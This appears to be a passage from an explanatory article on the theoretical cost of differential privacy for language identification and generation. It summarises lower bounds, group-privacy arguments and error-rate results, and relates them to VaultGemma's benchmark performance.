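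A private generator can need many more strings than an ordinary one. For some lists of k languages, an ordinary generator needs one string before it is always right, whichever language the opponent chose, while a private one needs on the order of k/ε. To prove this, Mehrotra and colleagues construct roughly 2^k situations that each require a different answer. On any given input, a private generator must give at least one of these answers with probability at most about 1/2^k. But that answer is the only correct one for some other input of n strings, where the generator must give it at least two-thirds of the time. By group privacy, changing all n strings can raise a probability by a factor of at most e^(nε), so n must be at least about 0.7k/ε. For 1,000 languages and ε = 2, that is around 350 strings.

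Identification suffers much more. In the example of minimum lengths, suppose the opponent's language contains all strings of at least seven letters. An ordinary learner identifies it as soon as a seven-letter string appears, but a private learner never can. Consider a series that lists the language with an eight-letter minimum, with some repeats. The learner must settle on that language, so the probability that it settles on the language with a seven-letter minimum is zero. There are only finitely many seven-letter strings, so replacing a finite number m of the repeats with them turns the series into a list of the language with the seven-letter minimum. By group privacy, the probability that the learner settles on that language is now at most e^(mε) × 0 = 0. Mehrotra and colleagues prove the same for any collection containing two languages that share infinitely many strings, where one has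 only finitely many strings that the other lacks.

This barrier to private identification depends on an adversary who can reveal the strings that distinguish the correct language as rarely as possible. If the strings are instead drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the distinguishing ones keep recurring, and identification is possible with privacy for every list of languages where it is possible without privacy.

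*On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is about how fast errors shrink as the number of randomly drawn strings grows. At any fixed ε, privacy leaves the known rate for identification unchanged, but pure differential privacy can slow generation. A generator has to detect which strings exist. A string with probability p is missing from n random draws with probability about e^(−np), but changing only about np of the draws would remove it. Under pure differential privacy, the probability of failure can therefore rise to about e^(−εnp). At ε = 0.1, the generator may need roughly ten times as much data for the same error.

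That result assumes the generator has some public information about where valid strings can be found. Li and colleagues show that without this information, the error of a purely private generator cannot shrink exponentially for some lists of only two languages. Allowing a small δ restores the exponential rate in those cases, provided δ does not shrink exponentially as the amount of data grows.

In all of these theorems, a generator succeeds if its strings are valid and new. It can do this by producing only one safe type of sentence and nothing from the rare parts of the language. TriviaQA and FactScore test those rare parts, which is why privacy can cause almost no loss of quality in the theory but a large loss for VaultGemma.
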